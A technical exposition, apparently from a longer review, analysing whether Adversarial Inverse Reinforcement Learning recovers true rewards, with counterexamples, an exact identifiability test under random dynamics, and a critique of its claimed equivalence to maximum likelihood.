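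As shown in the previous section, the remaining constant can change behaviour when episodes end, unless it also applies to the end state. This matters for AIRL because its training loss is an undiscounted sum over time steps, and Gleave and Toyer note that this sum is finite only if episodes end. The discriminator is trained only on the steps before the end, so it cannot learn a reward for the end state.

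### Which environments link their states

Two states can be reachable from each other without being linked. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a two-state cycle in which A always leads to B and B always leads to A. Neither state can lead to both A and B, so the two are not linked. The agent never has a choice, so its behaviour cannot identify the reward. If the agent could also stay where it is, A could lead to either A or B, and the condition would hold.

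The L/R problem from the previous section fails for another reason. S can lead to either X or Y, which links X and Y, but no state leads to S, so the reward at S had a separate free constant.

Gleave and Toyer's other example is a checkerboard grid on which every action moves the agent to an adjacent cell, and so to a cell of the other colour. On any ordinary board, all the black cells are linked to each other, and so are all the white cells, but no chain of links joins a black cell to a white one.

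Cao and colleagues give a general way to change the reward in such cases without changing behaviour. On the checkerboard, it adds a number c to the reward of every white cell and subtracts c/γ from the reward of every black cell. At γ = 0.9, for example, adding 0.9 to the white cells and subtracting 1 from the black cells leaves the soft value unchanged on white cells and lowers it by 1 on black cells, as the table shows.

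| Current cell | Change in its reward | Change in the discounted value of the next cell | Total change for every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +0.9 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 | 0 |
| Black | −1 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | −1 |

Every action in a given cell gains or loses the same amount, so the soft-optimal policy is unchanged. More simply, the agent spends every other step on white whatever it does, so a bonus for white cells can't affect its choices. The demonstrations don't limit the size of the bonus.

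Now suppose the new environment adds a "stay" action. The altered reward overvalues white cells by 1.9 relative to black ones, and the agent can now act on the difference. For example, let the true reward be zero everywhere on an 8-by-8 board whose edges wrap round, so that each cell has four neighbours. Under the true reward, a soft-optimal agent chooses evenly among its five actions, so it stays put 20 per cent of the time. Under the altered reward, it would stay 44 per cent of the time on white cells and 7 per cent on black ones, as calculated from the soft Bellman equations.

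The problem would not have arisen if the expert could have used the "stay" action during the demonstrations. A single cell that allows staying is enough, because the agent's next cell from there can be either colour. A grid where walking into a wall leaves the agent in place already has such cells along its border.

### Do realistic tasks meet the condition?

Fu and colleagues state without proof that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the decomposability condition. *f-IRL* (2020), which presents a later method for recovering rewards, calls the condition mild and also considers it met in its own experiments. Gleave and Toyer, however, call the condition strong and report that they could not determine whether standard benchmarks, such as Atari games or the robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo, meet it.

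The condition can fail even in a simplified physical system, such as a puck on a line. The state is the puck's position x and velocity v, an action is a push a, and the next state is (x + v, v + a). The push affects the next velocity but not the next position, so two states that share a predecessor always have the same position. No chain can link states with different positions, so the condition fails.

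For example, suppose that the expert's reward is the puck's velocity, r = v. At γ = 0.9, the reward x/9, where x is the puck's position, produces the same behaviour. One extra unit of velocity now puts the puck one unit further along at every later step, and the discounted sum of 1/9 per step, starting from the next step, is 9 × 1/9 = 1. Both rewards are state-only, and they don't differ by a constant. If the puck is later placed on a treadmill that cancels its motion, an agent trained on v will still push, but one trained on x/9 will have no reason to.

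Limiting g to simple functions, such as the linear g that Fu and colleagues used for their simulated robots, would not resolve this, because v and x/9 are both linear. If g depended only on position, the answer would be unique up to a constant, but it would be x/9 even though the expert valued velocity. The example does not settle the question for simulated robots, because their equations of motion are more complicated than the puck's and contact with the ground may create links that the puck lacks.

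Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different condition, that P − I has rank n − 1, which they consider easy to satisfy in practice. Here P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. But this condition does not guarantee recovery. In the two-state cycle, the rows of P − I are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the rank is 1, as required, yet every possible reward fits the behaviour.

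The derivation by Zhang and colleagues goes wrong in two steps. First, it averages over actions, which replaces a separate equation for each action with one equation per state and discards the comparison between actions that the linking argument relies on. It then solves for the value error as if the reward error were zero, although the reward error is what it needs to find. Zhang and colleagues also offer an environment that meets the decomposability condition but, they claim, prevents recovery. In it, one state can lead to itself or to either of two states that the agent never leaves. If a separate action leads to each destination, the linking argument applies directly and g is correct up to a constant.

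### When actions have costs

The recovery theorem assumes the expert's reward depends only on the state. For many real agents, the reward also depends on the action, because actions use fuel, money or effort.

Fu and colleagues' theorem that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must be state-only also depends on this assumption, which they introduce before the proof but leave out of the theorem statement. Without it, the theorem can't be right. A true reward that depends on actions is a counterexample, because it always yields the same policy as itself and is therefore disentangled under all dynamics.

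When the true reward depends on both state and action, the previous section's argument about actions that all lead to the same place shows instead that the learned reward must have the same differences between actions as the true one. A state-only reward has no differences between actions. If the true reward does, restricting the learned reward to states rules out the property that the restriction was meant to secure.

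AIRL may be unable to fit the expert. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, Fu and colleagues report a score of 1,840 for AIRL with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. The expert scored 1,811, and a random policy 988. The task's standard reward penalizes large actions, which may explain part of the drop, though they did not test this. The restriction lowered the score much less on the four-legged robot, from 1,239 to 1,089.

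econirl's *Identification Boundary*, a documentation page for a software package that includes AIRL, reports a similar failure. In a test with action-dependent rewards, all eight numerical checks failed, and the learned policy differed from the true one by a total variation distance of 0.40. Roughly speaking, 40 per cent of the probability was on the wrong actions. econirl suggests a warning sign: a discriminator loss that levels off above log 2, the loss from pure guessing. This can happen because D contains the policy's actual probabilities. If f can't equal log π_E, then D can't be 1/2 everywhere, even when the policy is perfect.

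A wrong reward can also fit perfectly, with no sign that it is wrong. If taking L now carries a penalty of 1 in the L/R problem, where X has reward 1 and Y has reward 0, the penalty cancels the benefit of reaching X, so the expert picks each action half the time. A state-only reward explains this by making X and Y equally good. The discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, and training has reached its global optimum. If the destinations are then swapped, L carries the penalty and leads to Y, while R has no penalty and leads to X. An agent trained on the true reward picks R with probability 0.881, but one trained on the learned reward still picks each action half the time.

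Letting g depend on the action allows it to represent action costs, but makes the split between g and h arbitrary. Kang points out that for any function h, some g(s, a) makes f equal to log π_E, so every choice of h yields a global optimum. One choice makes g the true reward and another makes it the soft advantage, and both achieve the same value of the training objective.

Rawat and Rust observe that state-only rewards are rare in economic applications, where what people gain or lose typically depends on what they choose. For example, a household pays for a car when it chooses to buy one, and a reward that depends only on the current state cannot include that price.

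## Does the recovery guarantee survive random dynamics?

The recovery theorem in the previous section assumed that each action leads to one definite next state. In many environments, the same action can lead to different next states, as when a robot's foot sometimes slips. Fu and colleagues limit their theorem about AIRL's discriminator to deterministic dynamics, but they state another theorem for dynamics of any kind. If the true reward is state-only, the dynamics meet the decomposability condition, and an IRL method finds a state-only reward that yields the expert's policy, then by this theorem the learned reward is disentangled under all dynamics.

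The recovery guarantee, as stated, does not hold under random dynamics. The demonstrations may not determine the reward, even if all states are linked. Even when they do, AIRL's usual discriminator generally can't represent the correct answer.

### The gap in the proof

Let g be the learned reward and h its soft value function, and let r and V be the true ones. As before, δ = g − r is the error in the reward and Δ = h − V is the error in the value. Both rewards explain the same policy, so both satisfy the general formula

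r(s) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[ V(s′) | s, a ],

with g and h in place of r and V for the learned reward. Subtracting one version from the other removes log π and leaves

γE[ Δ(s′) | s, a ] = Δ(s) − δ(s).

The right side does not depend on the action, so in any given state, the average of Δ over the next states must be the same for every action. Fu and colleagues infer something stronger, that Δ itself must be the same at every possible next state. The two statements are equivalent under deterministic dynamics, because an average over one state is the value at that state. Under random dynamics, the averages can be equal even when the values differ. For example, an even chance of 0 or 10 has the same average as a certain 5.

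Gleave and Toyer follow the same derivation for random dynamics up to this step, then assume determinism, so their version of the theorem covers only deterministic dynamics.

### Two states and two useless actions

The following counterexample is an original calculation, not a published result, but it is short enough to check by hand. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, a and b. Each action, taken in either state, leads to A or B with probability 1/2 each. Because A can lead to both states, they are linked, so the decomposability condition holds.

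Under a state-only reward, each action has the value r(s) plus the same discounted average of V(A) and V(B). The expert therefore takes each action half the time, whatever the reward is. If the true reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, a learned reward of 0 in A and 1 in B fits the demonstrations perfectly. The value error Δ is −1 in A and 1 in B, and its average over next states is zero for both actions, which satisfies the equation.

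Now suppose action a always leads to A and action b always leads to B, with γ = 0.9. An agent trained on the true reward picks a with probability 0.711, but one trained on the learned reward picks it with probability 0.289, so the learned reward is not disentangled.

Cao and colleagues give an even simpler case, an environment with a single action that can lead to any state. All states are linked, but the expert makes no choices that we could observe. They comment that Fu and colleagues do not state precisely what role the choice of actions plays in the decomposability condition.

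One might object that actions with no effect are a special case. But the problem can also arise when actions matter. Suppose there are three states, and the actions have these effects from every state:

| Action | Next state is A | Next state is B | Next state is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| b | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The expert's log-odds of choosing a over b are γ × 0.25 × (r(A) − r(C)). We can therefore infer from the demonstrations how much better A is than C, but nothing about the reward for B, because B comes up a quarter of the time whatever the expert does. If B is a rainy day, we can't learn whether the expert minds rain. That would matter if the new environment let the agent travel somewhere dry.

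### An exact test

Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. Multiplying it by Δ gives the average of Δ over next states. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, a state-only reward is identified up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only solutions Δ to

(P_a − P_b) Δ = 0 for every pair of actions a and b.

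One direction follows from the equation for the two errors. For any learned reward that fits, the average of Δ must be the same for every action. If only constants satisfy this condition, then Δ equals some number c everywhere, and the reward error δ = (1 − γ)c is also constant.

Conversely, suppose that some non-constant Δ satisfies the condition. Then Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s′) | s, a] is the same for every action and can serve as δ(s). By the general formula, the state-only reward r + δ yields the expert's policy, with V + Δ as its soft value function. The function δ is not constant, because it is at least (1 − γ) max Δ where Δ is largest and at most (1 − γ) min Δ where Δ is smallest, and the first bound is greater than the second.

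Cao and colleagues prove the same result in slightly different notation. They compare each action with one fixed reference action, which is enough because the difference between any two actions follows from these comparisons. They state the result for discount factors from 0 upwards, but it fails at 0. An expert with a discount factor of 0 ignores the future, so under a state-only reward it has no reason to prefer one action over another, and its demonstrations are uninformative whatever the transition matrices are.

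The test requires the dynamics but not the demonstrations, so it can be run before recording an expert. With n states and k actions, the test stacks the k − 1 difference matrices and checks that the result has rank n − 1. For a problem with 16 states and 4 actions, the size of Fu and colleagues' random problems, the stacked matrix has 48 rows and 16 columns and must have rank 15.

Decomposability is still necessary, so the checkerboard from the previous section fails this test too. Cao and colleagues also give a condition under which it is sufficient. From each state, the actions must produce as many linearly independent distributions over next states as there are possible next states. With three possible next states, for example, three independent distributions give three equations, which force Δ to be equal at all three. The rainy-day example has three possible next states but only two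 actions, so it does not meet the condition.

### Noise that does no harm

Randomness doesn't always make the reward harder to identify. Suppose that in a maze, each action works as intended most of the time, but with probability ε the agent slips and moves in a way that has nothing to do with the action it chose. Then P_a = (1 − ε)T_a + εN, where T_a is the intended deterministic movement and N describes the slips. Subtracting the matrix for another action removes N:

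P_a − P_b = (1 − ε)(T_a − T_b).

For any ε below 1, the test has the same solutions as it does without slipping. A reward that is identifiable in the deterministic maze is therefore still identifiable in the slippery one.

But the slips weaken the evidence. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are close to losing rank, small errors in the estimated policy and dynamics can become large errors in the reward. In the two-state problem, suppose action a leads to A with probability 0.51 and action b leads to A with probability 0.49. The problem passes the test, and if A is worth 1 more than B, the expert's log-odds of choosing a are 0.9 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.018. After 10,000 observed choices, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.02. The resulting standard error in the reward difference is 1.1, which is larger than the difference itself. With deterministic actions, the same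 number of choices would give a standard error of about 0.02 in the reward difference.

### The rank condition

Zhang and colleagues want to replace decomposability with the condition that P − I has rank n − 1, where P is the average transition matrix under the expert's policy. The two-state cycle showed that this condition is not sufficient under deterministic dynamics, and the two-state counterexample shows the same for random dynamics. In the counterexample, every entry of P is 1/2, so P − I has rows (−1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2). Its rank is 1, as required, but every state-only reward still fits.

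As the previous section explained, their derivation averages over the expert's actions, which discards the comparison between them. The equation for the two errors becomes

(I − γP) Δ = δ.

For any γ below 1, the matrix I − γP is invertible and so has rank n. Every possible reward error δ therefore has a matching Δ, and the equation doesn't restrict δ. Zhang and colleagues consider the case where the matrix has rank n − 1, which can't happen when γ is below 1. They derive their condition by letting γ approach 1.

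They acknowledge that nobody can test the condition when the dynamics are unknown, but expect it to hold because real environments are irregular. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the abstract of an undated talk, develops this idea using random matrix theory. It describes the rank condition as necessary and sufficient, and argues that the condition holds with high probability in large state spaces.

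In the simplest form of the argument, each row of P is a random probability distribution over all n states. When n is large, P is close to the matrix whose entries are all 1/n. One singular value of P − I is then zero and the others are close to 1, so P − I has rank n − 1.

But an environment can be nearly ideal by this standard even when the expert's behaviour contains no information about the reward. This happens in the n-state version of the counterexample, where every action leads to every state with probability 1/n and the other singular values are all exactly 1.

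A similar argument about the differences between actions would be valid. If we draw the rows of P_a and P_b independently at random, then P_a − P_b has rank n − 1 with probability one, so the dynamics pass the exact test. But in a large environment the expert's choices would be very weak evidence about the reward, because each action would scatter the agent almost evenly over all states. With 10,000 states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the expert would typically choose the better action about 50.3 per cent of the time.

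Mazes and robots also differ from such random matrices because only a few states can follow any given state. The random-matrix argument allows for obstacles that rule out some transitions from a small number of states, but in a maze nearly all transitions are impossible from every state.

Y. C. Zhang has withdrawn a newer version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, whose latest entry is dated 27 October 2024. The withdrawal doesn't by itself show that anyone found a mistake in the rank condition.

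### Why the discriminator cannot fit

Even where the demonstrations determine the reward, AIRL's structured discriminator has a problem of its own. At the global optimum, f must equal log π_E(a | s) on every possible transition. But in the form

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

the action affects f only through the next state that happened to follow. Gleave and Toyer point out that if two actions can both lead to the same next state, and the expert prefers one of them, no function of the current and next state can equal the logarithm of both probabilities.

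The two-state problem shows how much this matters once the actions have some effect. Suppose action a leads to A 80 per cent of the time, and b leads to B 80 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, and γ = 0.9. In both states the expert's log-odds of choosing a are 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54, so it picks a with probability 0.632. The problem passes the exact test. But both actions can lead from A back to A, and f has only one value for that transition, though it would have to be −0.46 for action a and −1.00 for action b.

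Fu and colleagues suggest that in random environments f can be seen as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. This is true in the sense that, with g = r and h = V, the average of f over next states is exactly log π_E. But the discriminator's loss also depends on how widely f scatters around that average, so being right on average is not enough. The table gives the loss for three choices of g and h when the policy already equals the expert's. (These figures and the ones that follow come from direct calculation, not from a published experiment.)

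| Choice of g and h | Reward difference g(A) − g(B) | Loss above that of pure guessing |
|---|---|---|
| True reward and true soft value | 1 | 0.032 |
| The same constant in both states | 0 | 0.017 |
| Best fit | 0.35 | 0.011 |

The true reward fits worse than a reward that assigns both states the same value. The best fit shrinks the difference between A and B to about a third of its true size. This effect is called regression dilution, in which noise in the measured explanatory variable flattens the slope of a fitted line. Here the sampled next state is a noisy measurement of where the action tends to lead.

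An agent trained on the shrunken reward difference of 0.35 would pick a with probability 0.547, not 0.632, so the expert's policy is no longer an equilibrium. If the policy moves away from the expert's, it visits A less often than the expert does, and the discriminator raises the reward there. In long episodes, the policy and discriminator reach equilibrium when the policy picks a with probability 0.57 and the reward difference is 0.51, so even perfect training would get both the policy and the reward wrong.

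The size of the error depends on how random the dynamics are. If the actions worked 99 per cent of the time, the best fit at the expert's policy would give a reward difference of 0.95. So the theorem for deterministic dynamics may be a reasonable guide to environments that are only slightly random.

Fu and colleagues report that state-only AIRL recovered the true reward in their 16-state problems, which seems hard to reconcile with this calculation. They describe the transition matrices only as randomly drawn. Perhaps each action had a single outcome, or their implementation averaged over next states, which is easy when the dynamics are stored in a table.

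### Putting the dynamics into the shaping term

Averaging is in fact a remedy. Replace the sampled value of h with its expectation:

f(s, a) = g(s) + γE[ h(s′) | s, a ] − h(s).

With g = r and h = V, this equals log π_E exactly, so the discriminator can output 1/2 everywhere. If g is state-only and the environment passes the exact test, this solution is unique up to added constants. The earlier proof still applies because the errors in g and h satisfy the same equation at the global optimum. So a recovery theorem holds for random dynamics, but it requires the expected shaping term, and the exact test must replace decomposability.

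Computing the expectation requires a model of the dynamics, which the original AIRL was designed to do without. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024, a different group from Zhang and colleagues) learn such a model during training in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*. For the simulated robots, an ensemble of neural networks predicts a normal distribution over next states. The algorithm uses these predictions in the shaping term. It also generates artificial trajectories from them, so it needs less data from the environment itself.

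Their method repairs the discriminator but does not identify the reward, because its reward term depends on the action as well as the state. Every choice of h therefore has a matching g that fits the expert perfectly, just as in the deterministic case. Zhan and colleagues prove that shaping with the expected next-state value leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. The shaped and unshaped rewards are thus equally good for imitation, but this does not guarantee that training will find the true one.

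Errors in the dynamics model also become errors in the reward. In the two-state problem, suppose the model predicts that each action works 90 per cent of the time when the true figure is 80 per cent. The expert's log-odds of 0.54 then imply a reward difference of 0.54 / (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.75 instead of 1. The discriminator still fits perfectly, so its loss does not show the error.

Zhan and colleagues derive a bound on this kind of error. For any reward that explains the expert under the true dynamics, they state, some reward explains the same expert under the learned dynamics and differs from it by at most

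γ / (1 − γ) × |S| × ε × R_max,

where |S| is the number of states, ε is the error in the predicted probabilities and R_max is the largest possible reward. The bound goes to zero as the model improves. It is loose, though. With γ = 0.99, 100 states and an error of 0.01, it permits a difference of 99 times the largest reward. It also concerns the best match among all the rewards that fit, and training might find a different one.

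Zhan and colleagues added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to simulated robot tasks. They compared their method with AIRL and other imitation methods, both with and without the noise. The table shows the scores on three of the five tasks with 1,000 expert trajectories.

| Task | Expert | AIRL | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, noisy | 1,114 | 709 | 1,163 |
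| Walker, noisy | 3,269 | 3,051 | 3,498 |
| Hopper, noisy | 1,516 | 2,744 | 2,859 |
| Half-Cheetah, noise-free | 13,499 | 3,238 | 6,510 |
| Walker, noise-free | 4,521 | 3,624 | 4,397 |
| Hopper, noise-free | 3,263 | 3,386 | 3,507 |

The new method beat AIRL on all three noisy tasks, with a tenth as many steps in the environment. The gap could be larger when demonstrations were scarce. On the noisy Walker task with ten trajectories, the new method scored 2,509 against AIRL's 1,171. It also did better on two Atari games, which are random because the console sometimes repeats the previous action. On Battle Zone, it scored 14,400 against 1,200 for a version of AIRL adapted to images.

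These results are weak evidence that the expected shaping term caused the improvement. Under deterministic dynamics the expected and sampled terms are the same, so the expected term cannot explain an advantage without noise. Yet relative to AIRL's score, the advantage on Half-Cheetah and Walker was larger without noise than with it, and on Hopper it was about 4 per cent either way. The methods also differed in their reinforcement learning algorithm, reuse of old data and use of artificial trajectories. Zhan and colleagues did test the components separately, and report that both the shaping and the model-based training contributed and that the model-based training was especially important for sample efficiency. All the scores measure imitation in the training environment, so they do not show whether the reward is correct.

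In a small environment, one can avoid the discriminator by estimating the policy and the dynamics from counts. The next step is to look for a V that satisfies the earlier equations for state-only rewards, in which the expert's preference between two actions comes entirely from where they lead. With estimated probabilities, these equations will rarely have an exact solution. When they don't, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution, which gives a reward that, by one measure, depends on the action as little as possible. If the environment passes the exact test, that solution is unique up to a constant.

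## Is the training procedure equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation?

Maximum causal entropy IRL picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. Fu and colleagues present AIRL as a practical way to do the same, and argue in an appendix that its discriminator follows the gradient of the likelihood. If so, every small enough discriminator update before the optimum would make the demonstrations more probable. This is a stronger claim than saying that AIRL has the right global optimum, because it concerns the whole course of training. The claim holds only under conditions that training does not generally meet.

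### The argument for equivalence

Fu and colleagues leave out discounting. They give a trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, times the probabilities of its state transitions. Let p_θ be the behaviour that the reward r_θ implies, and let ∇ stand for the derivative with respect to θ. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then

Σ_t ( E_expert[ ∇r_θ(s_t, a_t) ] − E_{p_θ}[ ∇r_θ(s_t, a_t) ] ).

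Following this gradient raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where an agent pursuing the current reward would go. The gradient is zero when these two effects cancel.

Sampling from p_θ is the expensive part, so Fu and colleagues use importance sampling, as guided cost learning does. With samples from some other distribution μ, the gradient becomes

Σ_t ( E_expert[ ∇r_θ ] − E_μ[ (p_θ/μ) ∇r_θ ] ).

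The distribution μ is an equal mixture of the current policy and a rough density model fitted to the demonstrations. Including the demonstrations keeps the importance-sampling estimate from becoming too noisy early in training, when the policy rarely visits the states and actions the expert does.

The discriminator maximises E_expert[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)], summed over time steps. Substituting AIRL's formula for D and differentiating gives

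The gradient of the discriminator's objective with respect to the parameters of f is Σ_t ( E_expert[ ∇f ] − E_mix[ w ∇f ] ), where E_mix is the expectation over an equal mixture of expert and policy samples and w = exp f(s, a) / ( ½ exp f(s, a) + ½ π(a | s) ).

Here "mix" is the discriminator's training data, half from the expert and half from the policy. Multiplying the top and bottom of w by d_π(s), the frequency with which the policy visits state s, gives

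w = exp f(s, a) d_π(s) / ( ½ exp f(s, a) d_π(s) + ½ π(a | s) d_π(s) ).

This gradient looks like the importance-sampled likelihood gradient, with f as the reward, the numerator of w replacing p_θ and the denominator replacing μ. Fu and colleagues conclude that the two gradients match when the policy maximises its objective, because the numerator then equals p_θ.

Kang sets out the two assumptions behind this step. The first is that the denominator equals the density of the data the discriminator sees, which requires exp f(s, a) d_π(s) to equal the expert's frequency for the pair (s, a). The second is that the numerator equals p_θ, which requires the policy to be soft-optimal for f and exp f to equal that policy, so exp f must sum to one over the actions in each state. A policy can maximise its objective without exp f meeting this condition.

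### One state and two actions

An example with one state and two actions shows the gap. The expert picks action a with probability 0.8 and action b with probability 0.2. The learned function starts at f = (0, 0), and the policy is the softmax of f, so each action's probability is proportional to exp f. The policy therefore starts at (0.5, 0.5), which is exactly soft-optimal for f.

The likelihood gradient is the expert's probabilities minus the policy's, or (0.3, −0.3). It raises f for a and lowers it for b.

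For the discriminator, exp f is 1 for both actions, so D = 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3 for both. Its gradient for an action is π_E (1 − D) − π D, which gives

- for a: 0.8 × 1/3 − 0.5 × 2/3 = −0.067
- for b: 0.2 × 1/3 − 0.5 × 2/3 = −0.267.

The discriminator gradient lowers f for both actions, including the one that the policy takes too rarely. This happens because the values of exp f add up to 2 instead of 1, which makes the discriminator label too much of the data as the expert's. The likelihood gradient does not lower both entries of f, because adding a constant to both leaves the policy, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged.

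In this case the update still helps, since f falls faster for b than for a and the policy shifts towards a. But the update can also hurt. Suppose f = (log 7, log 3), which gives the policy (0.7, 0.3). The likelihood gradient is (0.1, −0.1), while the discriminator gradient is (−0.564, −0.255). Now f falls faster for a, and the policy moves away from the expert. If the steps are small and the policy stays proportional to exp(f), each update makes the demonstrations less likely until the probability of a has dropped from 0.70 to about 0.60, after which it climbs to 0.80.

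| f for actions a and b | Policy | Likelihood gradient | Discriminator gradient | Effect of a small discriminator step on the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, −0.3) | (−0.067, −0.267) | Rises |
| (log 7, log 3) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.1, −0.1) | (−0.564, −0.255) | Falls |
| (log 0.5, log 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.15, −0.15) | Rises |
| (log 0.8, log 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | None |

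Training nevertheless ends in the right place. When the policy is the softmax of f, the discriminator gradient for any action simplifies to

( π_E(a) − exp f(a) ) / ( 1 + Σ_b exp f(b) ).

The denominator is positive, so the gradient is negative when exp f(a) is above the expert's probability of a and positive when it is below. With small steps, each entry of f moves steadily to the logarithm of the expert's probability. Starting from (0, 0), f ends at (−0.223, −1.609).

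Following the likelihood gradient from the same start would lead to (0.693, −0.693) instead, because that gradient never changes the sum of the two entries. The two answers differ by a constant and give the same policy. So in this example AIRL and maximum likelihood agree about the policy in the end, though AIRL takes a different route. (One state is a favourable case, because the expert and the policy cannot differ in which states they visit.)

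### Why whole trajectories are easier

Finn and colleagues had made the same argument for whole trajectories, where it works better. Their discriminator contains a separate learned number Z:

D(τ) = ( exp f(τ) / Z ) / ( exp f(τ) / Z + π(τ) ).

"A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models" (Finn et al., 2016) proves that the value of the parameter Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is an importance-sampling estimate of the normalising constant. With that Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss equals the gradient of the estimated likelihood objective.

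This equality is exact, but the estimate involves an approximation. Half the samples come from the demonstrations, whose density is unknown, so Finn and colleagues use the current model, exp f(τ)/Z, instead. They treat the resulting weights as constants when taking the derivative.

The substitution does no harm if the policy has caught up with the current reward. In that case exp f(τ)/Z equals π(τ), so every sample has weight 1. The second term of the gradient becomes a plain average over the mixture, half of which is the expert's data, and the total is

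E_expert[∇f] − ½ E_expert[∇f] − ½ E_π[∇f] = ½ ( E_expert[∇f] − E_π[∇f] ).

That is exactly half the likelihood gradient. Halving a gradient changes the length of each step but not its direction.

In the one-state example a trajectory is just one action, so this version applies there too. At the starting point f = (0, 0), the best Z is 2, D is 1/2 for both actions, and the gradient is (0.15, −0.15). Z accounts for the overall level of f, so training f only has to fit the difference between the actions.

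AIRL has no normalizing constant Z, and a single constant would not be enough in an environment with many states. The weights are correct only if exp f sums to one over actions in each state. AIRL does not enforce this condition, so f has to be normalized through training.

### Are the weights right only at the global optimum?

*f-IRL* challenges the claimed equivalence. The discriminator's weights are the correct importance weights only if exp f simultaneously equals the expert's policy, the soft-optimal policy for f and the current policy, which happens only at the global optimum. The paper concludes that AIRL is not equivalent to maximum entropy IRL and possibly optimises a biased objective. It draws the same conclusion about the trajectory-level method.

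The first two rows of the table show that the gradient can be badly biased. But the argument establishes only that the weights are wrong away from the optimum, and wrong weights can still give the right direction. In the third row, where f = (log 0.5, log 0.5), the correct importance weights are 0.77 for a and 1.43 for b, while the discriminator gives both actions weight 1. Its gradient is still exactly half the likelihood gradient, although the policy is far from the expert's. The trajectory-level method has the same property whenever its policy is optimal for its current reward.

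Gleave and Toyer prove the general version of this third case. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. The problem is undiscounted.
2. The dynamics are deterministic.
3. The function f is already the soft advantage for some reward r_θ, and the current policy is the soft-optimal policy for that reward.

Minimising the discriminator's loss is then equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. Condition 3 gives exp f = π, so D is 1/2 for every pair, whether or not the policy resembles the expert's. Differentiating the loss gives

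½ ( E_expert[ Σ_t ∇f ] − E_π[ Σ_t ∇f ] ).

This has the form of the likelihood gradient, but with f in place of the reward. The difference between f and r_θ is V(s′) − V(s). Summed along an undiscounted trajectory, these terms cancel in pairs and leave only the value of the starting state. That value also cancels, because the expert and the policy start from the same states.

Gleave and Toyer note that f may never be a soft advantage during training, so the theorem does not prove that AIRL converges. They offer the theorem as intuition for why AIRL often works well in practice.

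The one-state example shows how the condition fails. In that example, f is a soft advantage whenever the values of exp f sum to 1, as they do at (log 0.5, log 0.5). After one full gradient step, f is (−0.543, −0.843) and the sum is 1.011, so the condition no longer holds. The error is small, though. The next gradient is (0.109, −0.115), compared with (0.113, −0.113) for half the likelihood gradient. AIRL should therefore stay close to maximum likelihood if f starts close to a soft advantage and the policy stays close to optimal for the current f. But the algorithm does not ensure that f starts there. For example, if a neural network initially outputs values near zero for four actions, the values of exp f sum to about 4 instead of 1.

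Exact gradients can be computed, but they require more computation. Before each reward update, *f-IRL* trains a soft-optimal policy for the current reward. It then computes the exact gradient of its own objective with a formula that compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state. According to *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), the versions of *f-IRL* that use the Kullback–Leibler divergence essentially maximise the likelihood. However, the exact formula gave little guidance in high-dimensional problems when the learner was still far from the expert. For those problems, *f-IRL* mixes expert trajectories into the calculation, so the gradient becomes unbiased only at convergence, much as in AIRL.

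### Discounting and random dynamics

Gleave and Toyer call the connection between maximum causal entropy IRL and methods such as AIRL "far from exact". One reason they give is that the discriminator's objective matches the likelihood only without discounting, but researchers routinely use AIRL with discounting.

With a discount factor γ below 1, f differs from the reward by γV(s′) − V(s). The discriminator's loss weights every time step equally, so these terms no longer cancel along a trajectory, and each intermediate state leaves a remainder of −(1 − γ)V(s). At γ = 0.99 the remainder is only 1 per cent of the value, but the value can be a hundred times the reward for one step, so the remainder can be as large as that reward. It affects the gradient whenever the expert and the policy visit different states.

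The first step of the derivation is a problem when the dynamics are random. Fu and colleagues give each trajectory a probability proportional to its transition probabilities times the exponential of its reward. This describes a soft-optimal agent when the dynamics are deterministic, but when they are random it describes an agent that can partly control the outcomes of random transitions.

Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with an agent that can take a safe path to a goal or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a disaster. If the goal is worth 1 and the disaster −100, with no discounting, the formula gives the safe path a weight of e, the successful shortcut ½e and the failed shortcut ½e^(−100), which is practically zero. The model therefore assigns a probability of about one third to a successful shortcut and almost none to a disaster. No policy could produce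 these probabilities, because every attempt at the shortcut has an even chance of disaster. A soft-optimal agent would practically never try the shortcut.

Replacing the formula with the soft-optimal policy's behaviour avoids this problem and keeps the form of the likelihood gradient. The values in Gleave and Toyer's proof then cancel on average, so with unlimited data the result also holds for random dynamics if f is a function of state and action. This extension doesn't cover AIRL's structured discriminator, because its f generally cannot equal the soft advantage under random dynamics.

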